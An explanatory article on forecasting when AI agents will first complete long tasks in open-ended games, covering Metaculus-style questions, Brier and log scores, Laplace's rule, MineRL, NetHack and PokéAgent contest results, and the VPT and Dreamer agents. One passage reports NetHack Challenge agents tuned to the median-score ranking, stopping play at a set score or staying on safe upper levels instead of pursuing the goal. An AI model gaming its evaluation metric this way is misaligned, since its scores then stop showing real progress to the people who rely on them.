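# Forecasting when AI agents will first complete long tasks in open-ended games

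## What is being forecast: long tasks in open-ended games

An open-ended game is a video game with a large world, many possible goals and no fixed sequence of moves. Minecraft, in which players dig up and rearrange a world made of blocks, is the usual example. Pokémon, in which the player walks a character through a region and trains creatures to fight, has a story with an end but leaves much of the route to the player. Researchers use both games to test AI agents, which are AI systems that act in an environment, see the results and act again.

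For years people have tried to predict when an AI agent will first reach milestones such as mining a diamond in Minecraft or finishing a Pokémon game. A milestone is a stated achievement whose first occurrence people forecast. Most milestones involve long-horizon tasks, which take thousands of actions that depend on earlier ones, and in which success is visible only late.

### Why board games were easier

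The rules of Go fit on a page, both players see the whole board, and a game ends with a winner after a few hundred moves. The result comes late in Go too, but every game has one, so even a program that plays itself at random gets a win and a loss to learn from. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, put the number of self-play games used to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, at 4.9 million.

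Their paper sets out MineRL, a contest in which teams trained agents to find a Minecraft diamond. The agent starts at a random place with no items. It must chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace and make an iron pickaxe, because wooden and stone pickaxes can't mine diamonds. Then it has to find a diamond, which is two to ten times rarer than the game's other ores. An attempt ends after 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play. Guss and colleagues call it practically impossible to reach the diamond by naive random exploration. An agent that learns only from the reward for a diamond would therefore almost never receive it. In Scientific American's *AI Takes on Popular Minecraft Game in Machine-Learning Contest* (November 2019), William Guss, who led the contest, said that an agent acting at random might chop down a tree or two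 in the eight million steps that each team could use for training.

The organisers softened this by giving smaller rewards for the items along the way. Ordinary Minecraft's Survival mode, which most people play, has no specified reward at all. The researcher Rohin Shah told Scientific American that "there's no 'one thing' that humans do in Minecraft".

Besides giving reward late, these games show the agent only part of the world at a time. A Go player sees the whole board, but a Minecraft player sees only what is in front of the character, and a Pokémon player sees one small screen of a much larger map. The agent therefore has to remember where it has been and which doors it could not open. The subgoals also depend on one another. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the third of the game's eight gyms, strongholds that the player must beat, requires the player to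 first obtain a move called Cut and solve a puzzle with hidden buttons. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 milestones on the way to the first gym's badge.

Small error rates matter more in longer tasks. Suppose a task needs 1,000 correct decisions in a row and an agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If it can never recover from a mistake, it completes the task in about 37% of attempts (0.999^1000). Most mistakes in these games are recoverable, so the actual success rate depends heavily on whether the agent notices them.

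### Two families of agent

Developers build the first family by training a system on the game itself. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and shifts towards those that earned reward. In imitation learning, it copies recorded human play; the MineRL organisers supplied over 60 million recorded pairs of game state and human action for this purpose. Shah pointed out that an imitator that strays from what the humans did lands in a situation absent from the recordings, does worse there and strays further. Reinforcement learning in a game with rare rewards usually needs reward shaping, in which developers add rewards for intermediate progress. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, report that agents with heavy shaping have cleared Pokémon Red's first two gyms, but that training often still collapses into repeated loops, pointless menu presses or wandering. Their own system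 aims at goals near the start of the game, namely leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival.

The second family consists of general language models such as Gemini, Claude and GPT, which are trained mostly on text and images. To play at all, they need a harness, which is software that feeds the model game information, stores its notes and turns its output into button presses. A harness can help a great deal. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the one Gemini 2.5 Pro used to finish Pokémon Blue in May 2025. Since the model could make little of the raw Game Boy screen, the harness read the game's memory and passed on the relevant information as text. When the developer removed the images for a stretch of the game, the model played roughly as well as before. The harness also let the model call two specially prompted copies of itself,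 one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles. Even with this help, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the running record of play grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text), though the report calls this observation anecdotal.

When a model finishes a game, the result is partly due to its harness. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, describes an extreme case. Jev, which is a decision model rather than a language model, picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 guided it when it got stuck. Its developer says it beat the game in under a week, but it is hard to say how much of that result is due to Jev.

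The harness also determines what counts as a step: one cycle in which the model receives the game's state and responds with one or more actions. In MineRL, a step is a single frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second. A language model playing Pokémon may send a short sequence of button presses in one step. Step counts from different setups are therefore not directly comparable.

The families have begun to overlap. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent trained on gameplay that completed missions of up to five hours, some in games it had not been trained on. The researchers announced its successor, Lumine 2, in December 2026. They built it by further training an open language model on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in that time using only screen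 images. At five actions a second, that is more than 400,000 steps. *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる* (Kaneko, 2026) adds that its performance varies a lot from game to game.

### Two ways to put the question

Forecasting platforms use two types of question about milestones. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts, calls them binary and date range questions.

A binary question asks for the probability of an event by a deadline. A hypothetical example is whether an AI agent will finish a certain game before 1 January 2029. A forecaster who answers 40% thinks it somewhat more likely that no agent will. The forecaster's 40% answers are well calibrated if, over many questions, the events given that probability happen about 40% of the time.

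A date range question asks when the event will happen, and the forecaster spreads 100% of probability over the possible dates. Platforms summarise the spread by three dates. Suppose that for the same game they are:

| Point of the forecast | Date | Probability that the event happens by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | March 2028 | 25% |
| Median | October 2029 | 50% |
| Upper quartile | June 2032 | 75% |

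The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. People often quote it as "the prediction", which hides the spread. This forecaster puts only half of the probability on the four years and three months between the quartiles and a quarter on dates after June 2032, so an event in 2033 would not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. The answer to a deadline question is one point on the probability curve that answers a date question. For example, 40% by January 2029 falls between the first two rows.

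What Metaculus displays as the community prediction is the combined forecast of its users, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

A question's resolution is the ruling on whether and when the event happened, and the resolution criteria are the written conditions for that ruling. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. They bind forecasters even where the question's title suggests something else. If nobody can establish what happened, Metaculus administrators resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them, they annul it. Nobody gets a score in either case.

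A date question can also close before its event has happened. Metaculus once asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with a range that ended on 29 March 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "> March 29, 2022". Statisticians call such an outcome censored, because the true date is known only to be later than some limit. Questions about when something will first happen are prone to censoring. They can also give a skewed picture before their deadlines, because a question like "Will X happen before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline. Halfway to the deadlines of a batch of such questions, all the resolved ones will have resolved Yes.

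### Two ways to score the answer

The Brier score measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. For a yes/no question, with p as the probability given to Yes and o equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))²

The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, another crowd-forecasting site, calculates the Brier score for a 70% forecast of an event that then happened as (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.98. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Many people use only the first square, which halves every score, so Brier scores from different sources are directly comparable only if they use the same formula. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, presumably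 on the halved scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. That figure covers all its topics, and games are a tiny part of them.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under the log score, where higher is better and 0 is perfect, the same 70% forecast scores ln(0.7) = −0.36 if the event happens and ln(0.3) = −1.20 if it does not. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if the forecaster is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The Brier score's maximum penalty is finite, so it penalizes a forecaster less for being wrongly certain that no agent would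 find a diamond.

For a date question, the logarithm applies to the forecast's probability density, which is how concentrated its probability was around the date the event occurred. Metaculus scores a censored outcome like a yes/no question on whether the event would fall beyond the range. Someone who put 10% beyond the end of the range scores ln(0.1) = −2.30, whether the event comes a month later or never.

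Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. But a single result is not very informative under either rule, because an event that happens is compatible with sound forecasts of both 60% and 90%. It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and there are few game milestones to ask about.

### What is odd about predicting a first

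Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in past cases they consider comparable (the reference class). For example, a doctor estimating whether a patient will recover can look at how often similar patients did. When an outcome has never happened, the closest reference class contains no successes. The forecaster has to widen the class, perhaps to other games or other contests, and the estimate depends on how far they widen it.

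A first completion also depends on the best attempt that anyone makes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2%, the same agent has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Real attempts are not fully independent, because agents share weaknesses and developers learn from one another's failures, but more attempts still bring the date forward. A first completion is therefore poor evidence that an agent is reliable. Faisal notes that Lumine 2's developers published completion times without success rates or numbers of retries, and that nobody else has yet reproduced the results.

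A forecast of when AI will pass a milestone is also partly a forecast of how much someone will spend on it. MineRL allowed each team four days of training on one graphics card and at most six processor cores. When Guss said in 2019 that he expected no team to find a diamond in that first contest, his forecast was as much about those limits as about the state of AI. By contrast, Lumine 2's developers trained on 256 data-centre graphics cards, and OpenAI's Dota 2 system had used more than 11,000 years of play, according to Guss and colleagues.

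The date of a milestone also depends on someone choosing to attempt it. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, set up the Pokémon Blue run that Google's report describes. He started it as a live stream in March 2025 and kept changing the harness as the model ran into difficulties. If he had picked another game that spring, the same model might well have reached the milestone on a different date.

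## Competition results and the base rates they give

Contests are an obvious place to look for base rates because the organisers publish a goal and rules in advance, dozens of teams pursue the goal over the same few months, and the organisers report who succeeded. MineRL is the best example because it set the same goal, obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, three years in a row.

### The diamond task and its rewards

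*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes the task, which the organisers called ObtainDiamond. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what it carries. An attempt, or episode, ends when the agent finds a diamond, dies or reaches the 18,000-step limit. In each episode, the agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each item on the way to the diamond.

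| Item | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The contest's main rules limited training to eight million steps (the organisers call them interactions), or about 111 hours of play, equal to 444 full-length episodes. The organisers planned four days of training on one graphics card, but in 2019 they gave each finalist's agent six days, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020). Finalists submitted training code instead of a finished agent, and the organisers used it to train an agent from scratch in a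 version of the game with unfamiliar textures.

The limits were there to reward methods that learn from little data and to stop teams from winning with bigger computers.

### MineRL from 2019 to 2021

In 2019, 47 teams made 662 submissions and none found a diamond, as Guss had expected. The BBC's *Minecraft diamond challenge leaves AI creators stumped* reported that most new players learn how to dig one up in minutes. The winning team, CDS, averaged 61.61 points per episode. Milani and colleagues say its agent reached the "penultimate prerequisite item", which would be the iron ingot on the reward list.

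The organisers made the rules stricter for 2020. In 2019, teams could fix some of their agent's actions by hand, as long as the choice did not depend on what was happening in the game. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan to ban this and to hide the meaning of the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent received and sent lists of numbers instead of terms like "two logs" or "craft a pickaxe", and a separate neural network translated between the two. Without knowing which numbers meant "craft", a programmer could not write a rule for when to do it.

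Nobody found a diamond in 2020 either, although the number of teams had doubled to 95. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that the nine best finalists averaged 16.42 points, down from 25.84 in 2019. The 2020 average includes 72.51 points from a first-placed team that the organisers later disqualified for breaking the rules, so it overstates how well the field did. The best remaining score was 39.55, well below the 2019 best of 61.61.

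The 2020 proposal also forecast that participation would grow from about 1,000 people to 1,300, and submissions from 662 to more than 1,000. Kanervisto and colleagues count 707 people and 490 submissions, while the organisers' 2020 report gives 513 submissions. The organisers, with one previous year to go on, therefore overestimated the contest's size by a factor of about two. They attributed part of the shortfall in submissions to the pandemic.

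In 2021 the organisers kept the strict rules for the research track and added an intro track that dropped nearly all of them. Intro teams could write behaviour by hand, train on any hardware for as long as they liked, and submit only the finished agent. They could not modify the game.

No agent in the research track found a diamond. The winner, X3, scored 76.97, almost double the best valid score of 2020. The intro track's winner, WinOrGoHome, scored 645.55 and found diamonds in 21 of its 100 test episodes. AIcrowd's *neurips 2021 minerl competition* lists the submission period for that track as 9 June to 30 September. If the organisers kept to that timetable, the first MineRL diamond dates from those 16 weeks. The contest report doesn't give a more precise date.

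WinOrGoHome's agent was trained with reinforcement learning and a lot of human help. The team cut the possible actions down to 20 useful ones, blocked some of these when they made no sense, and added finer rewards to the official list. The agent trained on 2.5 billion frames of play, more than 300 times the research track's allowance. One copy of the MineRL software runs at no more than 300 steps a second, so it would have needed about 96 days to produce that much play.

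X3 came second in the intro track with 442.38 points. It wrote almost all of its agent's behaviour by hand and used learning only for chopping down trees. The team reported an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and a diamond in 10%. (Those percentages would imply an average of about 485, so they are presumably rounded or come from other runs than the scored one.)

Both teams also competed in the research track, which gives a useful comparison:

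| Team | Intro track score | Research track score |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |

The same teams attempted the same task in both tracks in the same year. This is not a controlled experiment, since they used different methods in the two tracks, but they had to because of the rules. For comparison, the best score under the strict rules rose by 37 points in a year.

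Kanervisto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to events that are necessary but rare. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent must craft a table, place it, face it and choose the right crafting action, but only once per episode. An agent learning from 444 episodes seldom sees this sequence, while a programmer can write it as a single if-then rule. The research agents' success rates dropped sharply at the wooden pickaxe, but the intro winner's did not.

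### What an average score conceals

MineRL ranked teams by their average reward per episode, but the reward table makes that average a poor guide to the milestone. X3 averaged 76.97 points, and two very different agents could score about the same. An agent that got as far as the stone pickaxe, four items short of the diamond, in 78 of 100 episodes and obtained nothing in the rest would average 77.2. An agent that found a diamond in five episodes and obtained nothing in the other 95 would average 78.6.

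An average score proves that an agent found diamonds only if it exceeds 547 points, the most an agent can score in an episode without one. WinOrGoHome's average of 645.55 therefore implies at least ten diamonds in 100 episodes, while X3's 442.38 is possible without any. Someone trying to forecast the first diamond from the 2019 and 2020 leaderboards would have needed to know how often agents reached each item, rather than their average scores.

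The number of test episodes matters as well. Suppose an agent finds a diamond in 1% of episodes. The chance that it finds at least one in 100 episodes is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

so an agent that fails 99 times in 100 would still probably give its contest a diamond. MineRL's organisers planned 500 test episodes for 2019, but ran 100 that year, 200 in 2020 and 100 again in 2021. For the same agent, 200 episodes raise the chance to 87% and 500 to 99%. Part of the answer to "will anyone find a diamond this year?" was thus up to whoever set the length of the test.

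An agent that finds a diamond in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of finding none in 100 episodes. A contest report of no diamonds in 100 episodes therefore rules out frequent success by the agents tested, but it is weak evidence against success rates of 1% or 2%.

If nine finalists each had a success rate of one in a thousand and played 100 episodes, their pooled results would have a 59% chance of including at least one diamond. That assumes their results are independent, which is doubtful. About 40% of the 2019 entries used code from the same starter library, according to Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, a post by one of the organisers. In 2020 at least four of the nine best teams simplified the agent's actions with the same clustering technique. Entries that share a method tend to get stuck at the same item, so the 662 submissions of 2019 amount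 to far fewer than 662 independent tries.

### Laplace's rule of succession

At the end of 2020, a forecaster had two failures and no successes. Taking the raw frequency as the forecast would mean giving 0% to a diamond in 2021, which is plainly too confident after two tries. The standard remedy is a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that every contest has the same unknown probability p of success, and that before the first contest all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. After s successes in n contests,

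probability of success in the next contest = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

One can estimate the chance of success in the next contest by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the frequency of success. After two failures, the estimate is 1/4 for the third contest. After a third failure, it is 1/5 for the fourth.

The same assumptions give the chance of a longer run of failures. For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, that comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m contests all fail, given that the first n did:

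probability of no success in the next m contests = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 2, as in the MineRL record, this is 3/(m + 3). Assuming a contest every year, the chance of a diamond reaches 25% by the 2021 contest, 50% by the 2023 contest and 75% by the 2029 contest. The 75% date is so late because two failures leave a lot of probability on very small values of p. The average waiting time under this formula is infinite.

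An agent obtained the diamond in 2021, at the early end of that forecast, but only in the track without the strict rules. The 25% forecast's score therefore depends on which track the question meant. It gets a Brier score of 1.125 (on the scale from 0 to 2) and a log score of −1.39 if any track counted, but 0.125 and −0.29 if only the research track counted.

One of two debatable choices behind the 25% is the assumption that all values of p are equally plausible at the start, which implies a 50% chance of a diamond in the first contest. Guss, who knew the task well, expected no diamonds. A common alternative adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, instead of one of each, and gives a probability of 1/6 after two failures and 1/8 after three.

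The other choice is what to count as a trial. If each submission counts as a trial, rather than each contest, there were 1,152 failures by the end of 2020 and 1,190 more trials in 2021. The formula then gives a 51% chance of at least one success among the 2021 submissions, twice the figure from counting contests. Neither unit is right, because submissions are too alike to count separately, and counting contests treats a year with 1,190 entries the same as one with 490.

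The assumption that p stays the same is a bigger problem, because in MineRL p both fell and rose. The fall in scores suggests that the stricter rules of 2020 made a diamond less likely than in 2019. The teams then improved, and the best score nearly doubled in 2021 under the same rules. The intro track raised the odds far more by allowing methods that the failed contests had forbidden. The two failures gave little evidence about how an agent with hand-picked actions and 2.5 billion frames of practice would do, because no such agent had taken part.

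When agents are improving, the estimate from Laplace's rule can fall while the true chance of success rises. If the chance of success starts at 5% and doubles with every contest, there is an 86% probability that the first two contests both fail. The chance is then 20% in the third contest, 40% in the fourth and 80% in the fifth. Laplace's rule gives 25%, 20% and 17% for those same contests if the failures continue. Its estimate falls because each failure counts as evidence that the task is harder than it looked, even when the agents are getting closer each time. Since the rule counts only successes and failures, an agent that gets as far as the iron ingot lowers the estimate as much as one that never finds a tree.

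Laplace's rule is still a useful starting point for someone who knows only the win-loss record. But a forecaster who also knows that the organisers are about to lift the rules should move their estimate far from 25%.

### Two other games: NetHack and Pokémon

One contest held three times provides little data, so contests in other games are worth considering too. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get out again, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Death is permanent, and each new attempt starts in a newly generated dungeon.

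Entrants in the 2021 NetHack Challenge had to write a program that wins the game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports 631 submissions over 144 days, and no agent came close to winning. In the final tests, each submission played 4,096 games. An agent with a success rate above about 0.07% would probably have won at least once, so the absence of a win is much stronger evidence of a low success rate than the MineRL result is.

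The rules were about as loose as those of MineRL's intro track, since teams could enter scripted bots, trained agents or mixtures of the two. Scripted bots took the top three places, and the best of them had nearly three times the median score of the best entry that used a neural network. The overall winner's median was 5,300 points, only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. It passed 30,000 points in one in 20 of the games it played as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. Games won by humans average 6.98 million points.

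The contest ranked teams by number of wins, then by median score. Nobody won, so the median score decided the ranking, and some teams tuned their agents to it. Hambro and colleagues saw agents that stopped playing once they had reached a certain score, and others that stayed on the upper levels, where weak characters survive longer but often starve. These tactics help an agent's median score but don't bring it closer to the amulet. When a milestone is out of reach, contestants have good reason to stop aiming for it, which makes the contest a weaker test of whether anyone could reach it.

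The PokéAgent Challenge of 2025 had a much nearer goal. In its speedrunning track, agents raced through 15 milestones in Pokémon Emerald, ending with the defeat of the first gym leader. The game kept running while an agent was thinking, so slow models lost time. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 22 teams with valid submissions finished the route.

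| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner tested | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best team using only a language model with a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Organisers' own agent, with its fastest model (mean) | about 2 hours 24 minutes |

Heatz combined both kinds of agent. A language model split the route into subgoals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The runner-up used reinforcement learning alone, and the other four finishers used language models with harnesses.

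Frontier models without a harness made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The organisers also tried harnesses made for programming, such as Claude Code, but the models using them lost track of their progress. The same models succeeded with a harness built for the game.

Karten and colleagues say they limited the task to the first gym so that teams could try out ideas quickly and at reasonable cost. The organisers of the NetHack Challenge instead chose a goal that no program had reached in the current version of the game. How often contest goals are met therefore depends partly on how ambitious the organisers are.

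Many game contests don't set a goal that every entrant could fail to reach. PokéAgent's other track ranked agents by their results in Pokémon battles against one another. The Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025 attracted 117 teams and included Pokémon Red and StarCraft II. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* says the challenge's final standings came from a weighted average of scores in four games. Such contests can show whether agents are improving, but they always produce a winner, so a win can't be counted as a milestone reached.

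### How the base rate depends on the reference class

That leaves six results from contests, or tracks of contests, with a stated goal.

| Year and contest | Goal | Met? | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MineRL | Find a diamond | No | Eight million interactions; little hand-written behaviour |
| 2020, MineRL | Find a diamond | No | Same interaction limit; meanings of inputs and actions hidden |
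| 2021, MineRL research track | Find a diamond | No | As in 2020 |
| 2021, MineRL intro track | Find a diamond | Yes, in 21 of the winner's 100 episodes | Any method and any hardware |
| 2021, NetHack Challenge | Win the game | No | Scripted bots, trained agents or both |
| 2025, PokéAgent speedrunning track | Beat the first gym in Pokémon Emerald | Yes, by 6 of 22 teams | Trained agents or language models with harnesses; game runs in real time |

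Different selections from these six rows give quite different base rates. The last column below applies Laplace's rule to each selection.

| Reference class | Goals met | Chance for the next contest |
|---|---|---|
| MineRL under strict rules | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| All MineRL tracks | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| Contests to finish a whole game | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| All six | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Contests without MineRL's training limits | 2 of 3 | 60% |

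The estimates run from 20% to 60%, and each class has some merit. For another diamond contest with the research track's rules, the first row is clearly the closest match, though it doesn't account for the rise in scores. The choice is harder for a contest to finish all of Pokémon Emerald with any method, because such a contest resembles the NetHack Challenge in requiring a complete game and PokéAgent in nearly everything else. Deciding which resemblance matters more takes knowledge of the games and the agents, and a forecaster with that knowledge no longer gets much from the base rate.

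Settling on a reference class would not make the estimate precise either. Even if the six results were independent draws with one fixed success rate, the 90% range for that rate would be 13% to 66%. But they are not independent, because four of them concern the same task, and X3 and WinOrGoHome account for the best 2021 results in both MineRL tracks. Removing a single result would also change the estimate a lot. If the MineRL organisers had not added an intro track, the count would be one in five, and Laplace's rule would give 29% instead of 38%.

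Another weakness of contests as evidence about firsts is that milestones also happen elsewhere. The laboratories that later found diamonds outside MineRL worked to their own budgets. In Pokémon, the outside result came before the contest. *Gemini 2.5* records that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, about two months before the PokéAgent Challenge opened with the first gym as its goal. That contest ended seven months after Gemini's run without producing a completed Pokémon game.

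## Laboratory results in Minecraft and the date of the first diamond

Agents had found diamonds before the 2021 contestants did. In June 2020, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* that their agent, ForgER, had solved the diamond task in the MineRL environment. ForgER learned from recorded human play, broke the task into subtasks and gradually discarded the poorer recordings. In September, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020) reported in *Align-RUDDER* that their agent had learned to mine a diamond from ten demonstrations. They rewarded it only for the diamond, and it inferred the subgoals from the demonstrations. It stayed within the contest's limit of eight million steps but wasn't evaluated in the contest.

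These early agents rarely succeeded. Patil and colleagues put the success rate of ForgER++ at 0.0667%, or one episode in 1,500. At that rate, an agent has only about a 12% chance of finding any diamond in 200 episodes, the length of the 2020 contest's final test, so the contest could easily have ended without a diamond even if ForgER++ had taken part.

### Video PreTraining: learning from unlabelled video

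The 2020 agents used simplified controls that let them craft an item in a single action, whereas a human player opens a menu and drags items into the right slots with the mouse. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent built at OpenAI that uses a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and takes 20 actions a second.

Random exploration is hopeless in Minecraft because chopping even one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, with the agent already facing the tree. An agent that chose at random between attacking and not attacking would succeed about once in 2^60 tries, or once in a billion billion.

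Copying humans would avoid this problem, and the internet has plenty of Minecraft videos. But a video shows only the screen and not which keys the player pressed, so an imitator has no actions to copy. The researchers filled in the missing actions as follows:

1. They paid contractors to play while software recorded the screen, keypresses and mouse movements.
2. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a labelling model, which looks at the frames before and after a given moment and infers what the player did.
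3. They collected about 270,000 hours of online video and filtered it down to about 70,000 hours of ordinary survival play without logos or other overlays.
4. The labelling model assigned an action to every frame of the filtered video.
5. They trained another network to predict each action from the preceding frames alone. This network could then play the game, by taking the actions it predicted.

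The method works because labelling is much easier than playing. If a menu appears on the next frame, the player must have just opened it, but predicting that the player is about to open it requires some idea of what they want. The labelling model got 90.6% of keypresses right on recordings it had not seen. The researchers later found that 100 hours of contractor play would have been nearly enough to train it.

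Step 5 took about nine days on 720 graphics cards, and the resulting agent still played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour against 5.44 for the contractors. The researchers trained it further on videos of the early game, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or nearly 25 years of play. During this phase they also penalised the agent for straying too far from its earlier imitation of humans, because otherwise it forgot skills such as smelting before it got far enough to need them.

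The table compares the final agent with human players who had the same goal and the same ten minutes.

| Item | Agent's success rate | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues claimed that their agent was the first to craft diamond tools, but not that it was the first to mine a diamond. They knew of no earlier published agent that used the full human controls, so June 2022 is the best date for the first diamond mined with those controls. Training on videos was essential, because an agent that started the same reinforcement learning from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably.

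### DreamerV3: practising in a predicted world

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, did without human recordings altogether. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns to predict what its actions will lead to and then practises inside those predictions. The procedure has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
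2. A network called the world model learns from this record. It compresses each screen into a short code, then learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will end, given the current code and an action.
3. Starting from moments in the record, the world model predicts about 16 steps ahead, which is less than a second of play. A second network, the actor, chooses the actions in this predicted play, and a third, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow after the 16 steps.
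4. The actor shifts towards actions with better predicted outcomes. It also plays the real game, which provides new material for the record.

The agent can therefore get a lot of practice out of a limited amount of real play. It trained on one graphics card for 8.9 days and took 100 million steps in the game. VPT's imitation phase alone used over 700 times as many card-days, though on an older type of card.

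DreamerV3 learned without human data, but the researchers still helped it. They gave the agent one point for each of 12 items, ending with the diamond. The intermediate points probably mattered a lot, because DreamerV3 discounts future rewards by 0.3% per step. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. The researchers also let the agent craft with single actions and made blocks easier to break, since an agent that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down.

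In the revised version of the paper, all ten DreamerV3 agents trained on Minecraft found at least one diamond, while none of the agents trained with three rival algorithms did. The "100%" is the share of DreamerV3 training runs that ever produced a diamond. At the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of its 30-minute episodes, so reading the 100% as a success rate per episode would overstate the agent's reliability by a factor of 250.

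The preprint came out in January 2023, 27 months before Nature published the paper on 2 April 2025. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* presented the result as a first on the day the paper was published. Danijar Hafner, who led the work, told the magazine that his team had built the algorithm without the diamond task in mind and tried the task only as an afterthought.

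### Language models that write programs

Several agents built in 2023 relied on what language models had learned about Minecraft in training. Voyager, the best known, used a model to write short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft bots. Voyager saved programs in a growing collection of skills, and an automatic curriculum proposed the next task. Other agents, including DEPS, GITM and JARVIS-1, added planners, memory or game knowledge designed for Minecraft. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), the longest tasks reported for such agents were mostly ones like obtaining diamond tools.

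Hafner and colleagues write that Voyager got about as far through the game's items as DreamerV3, but note that the Mineflayer library provides high-level actions. A program can tell the character to walk to a point or craft an item, and the library handles the movements. It also reports the types and positions of nearby blocks as text. Voyager's model therefore did not have to learn to see or steer, which took up most of VPT's training. However, it needed no training on the game.

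### Dreamer 4: learning only from recordings

Both VPT and DreamerV3 practised in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did not let Dreamer 4 do so, because they wanted to imitate the situation of a robot, for which trial and error is slow and can be dangerous. Their only Minecraft data was 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that OpenAI had published with VPT.

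In the first of three training phases, the world model learned to predict the next frames of the recordings from the player's actions. The researchers then extended it to imitate the contractors' actions and to predict when an item would be obtained. Finally, the agent improved through reinforcement learning inside the predicted world, without collecting more experience from the game.

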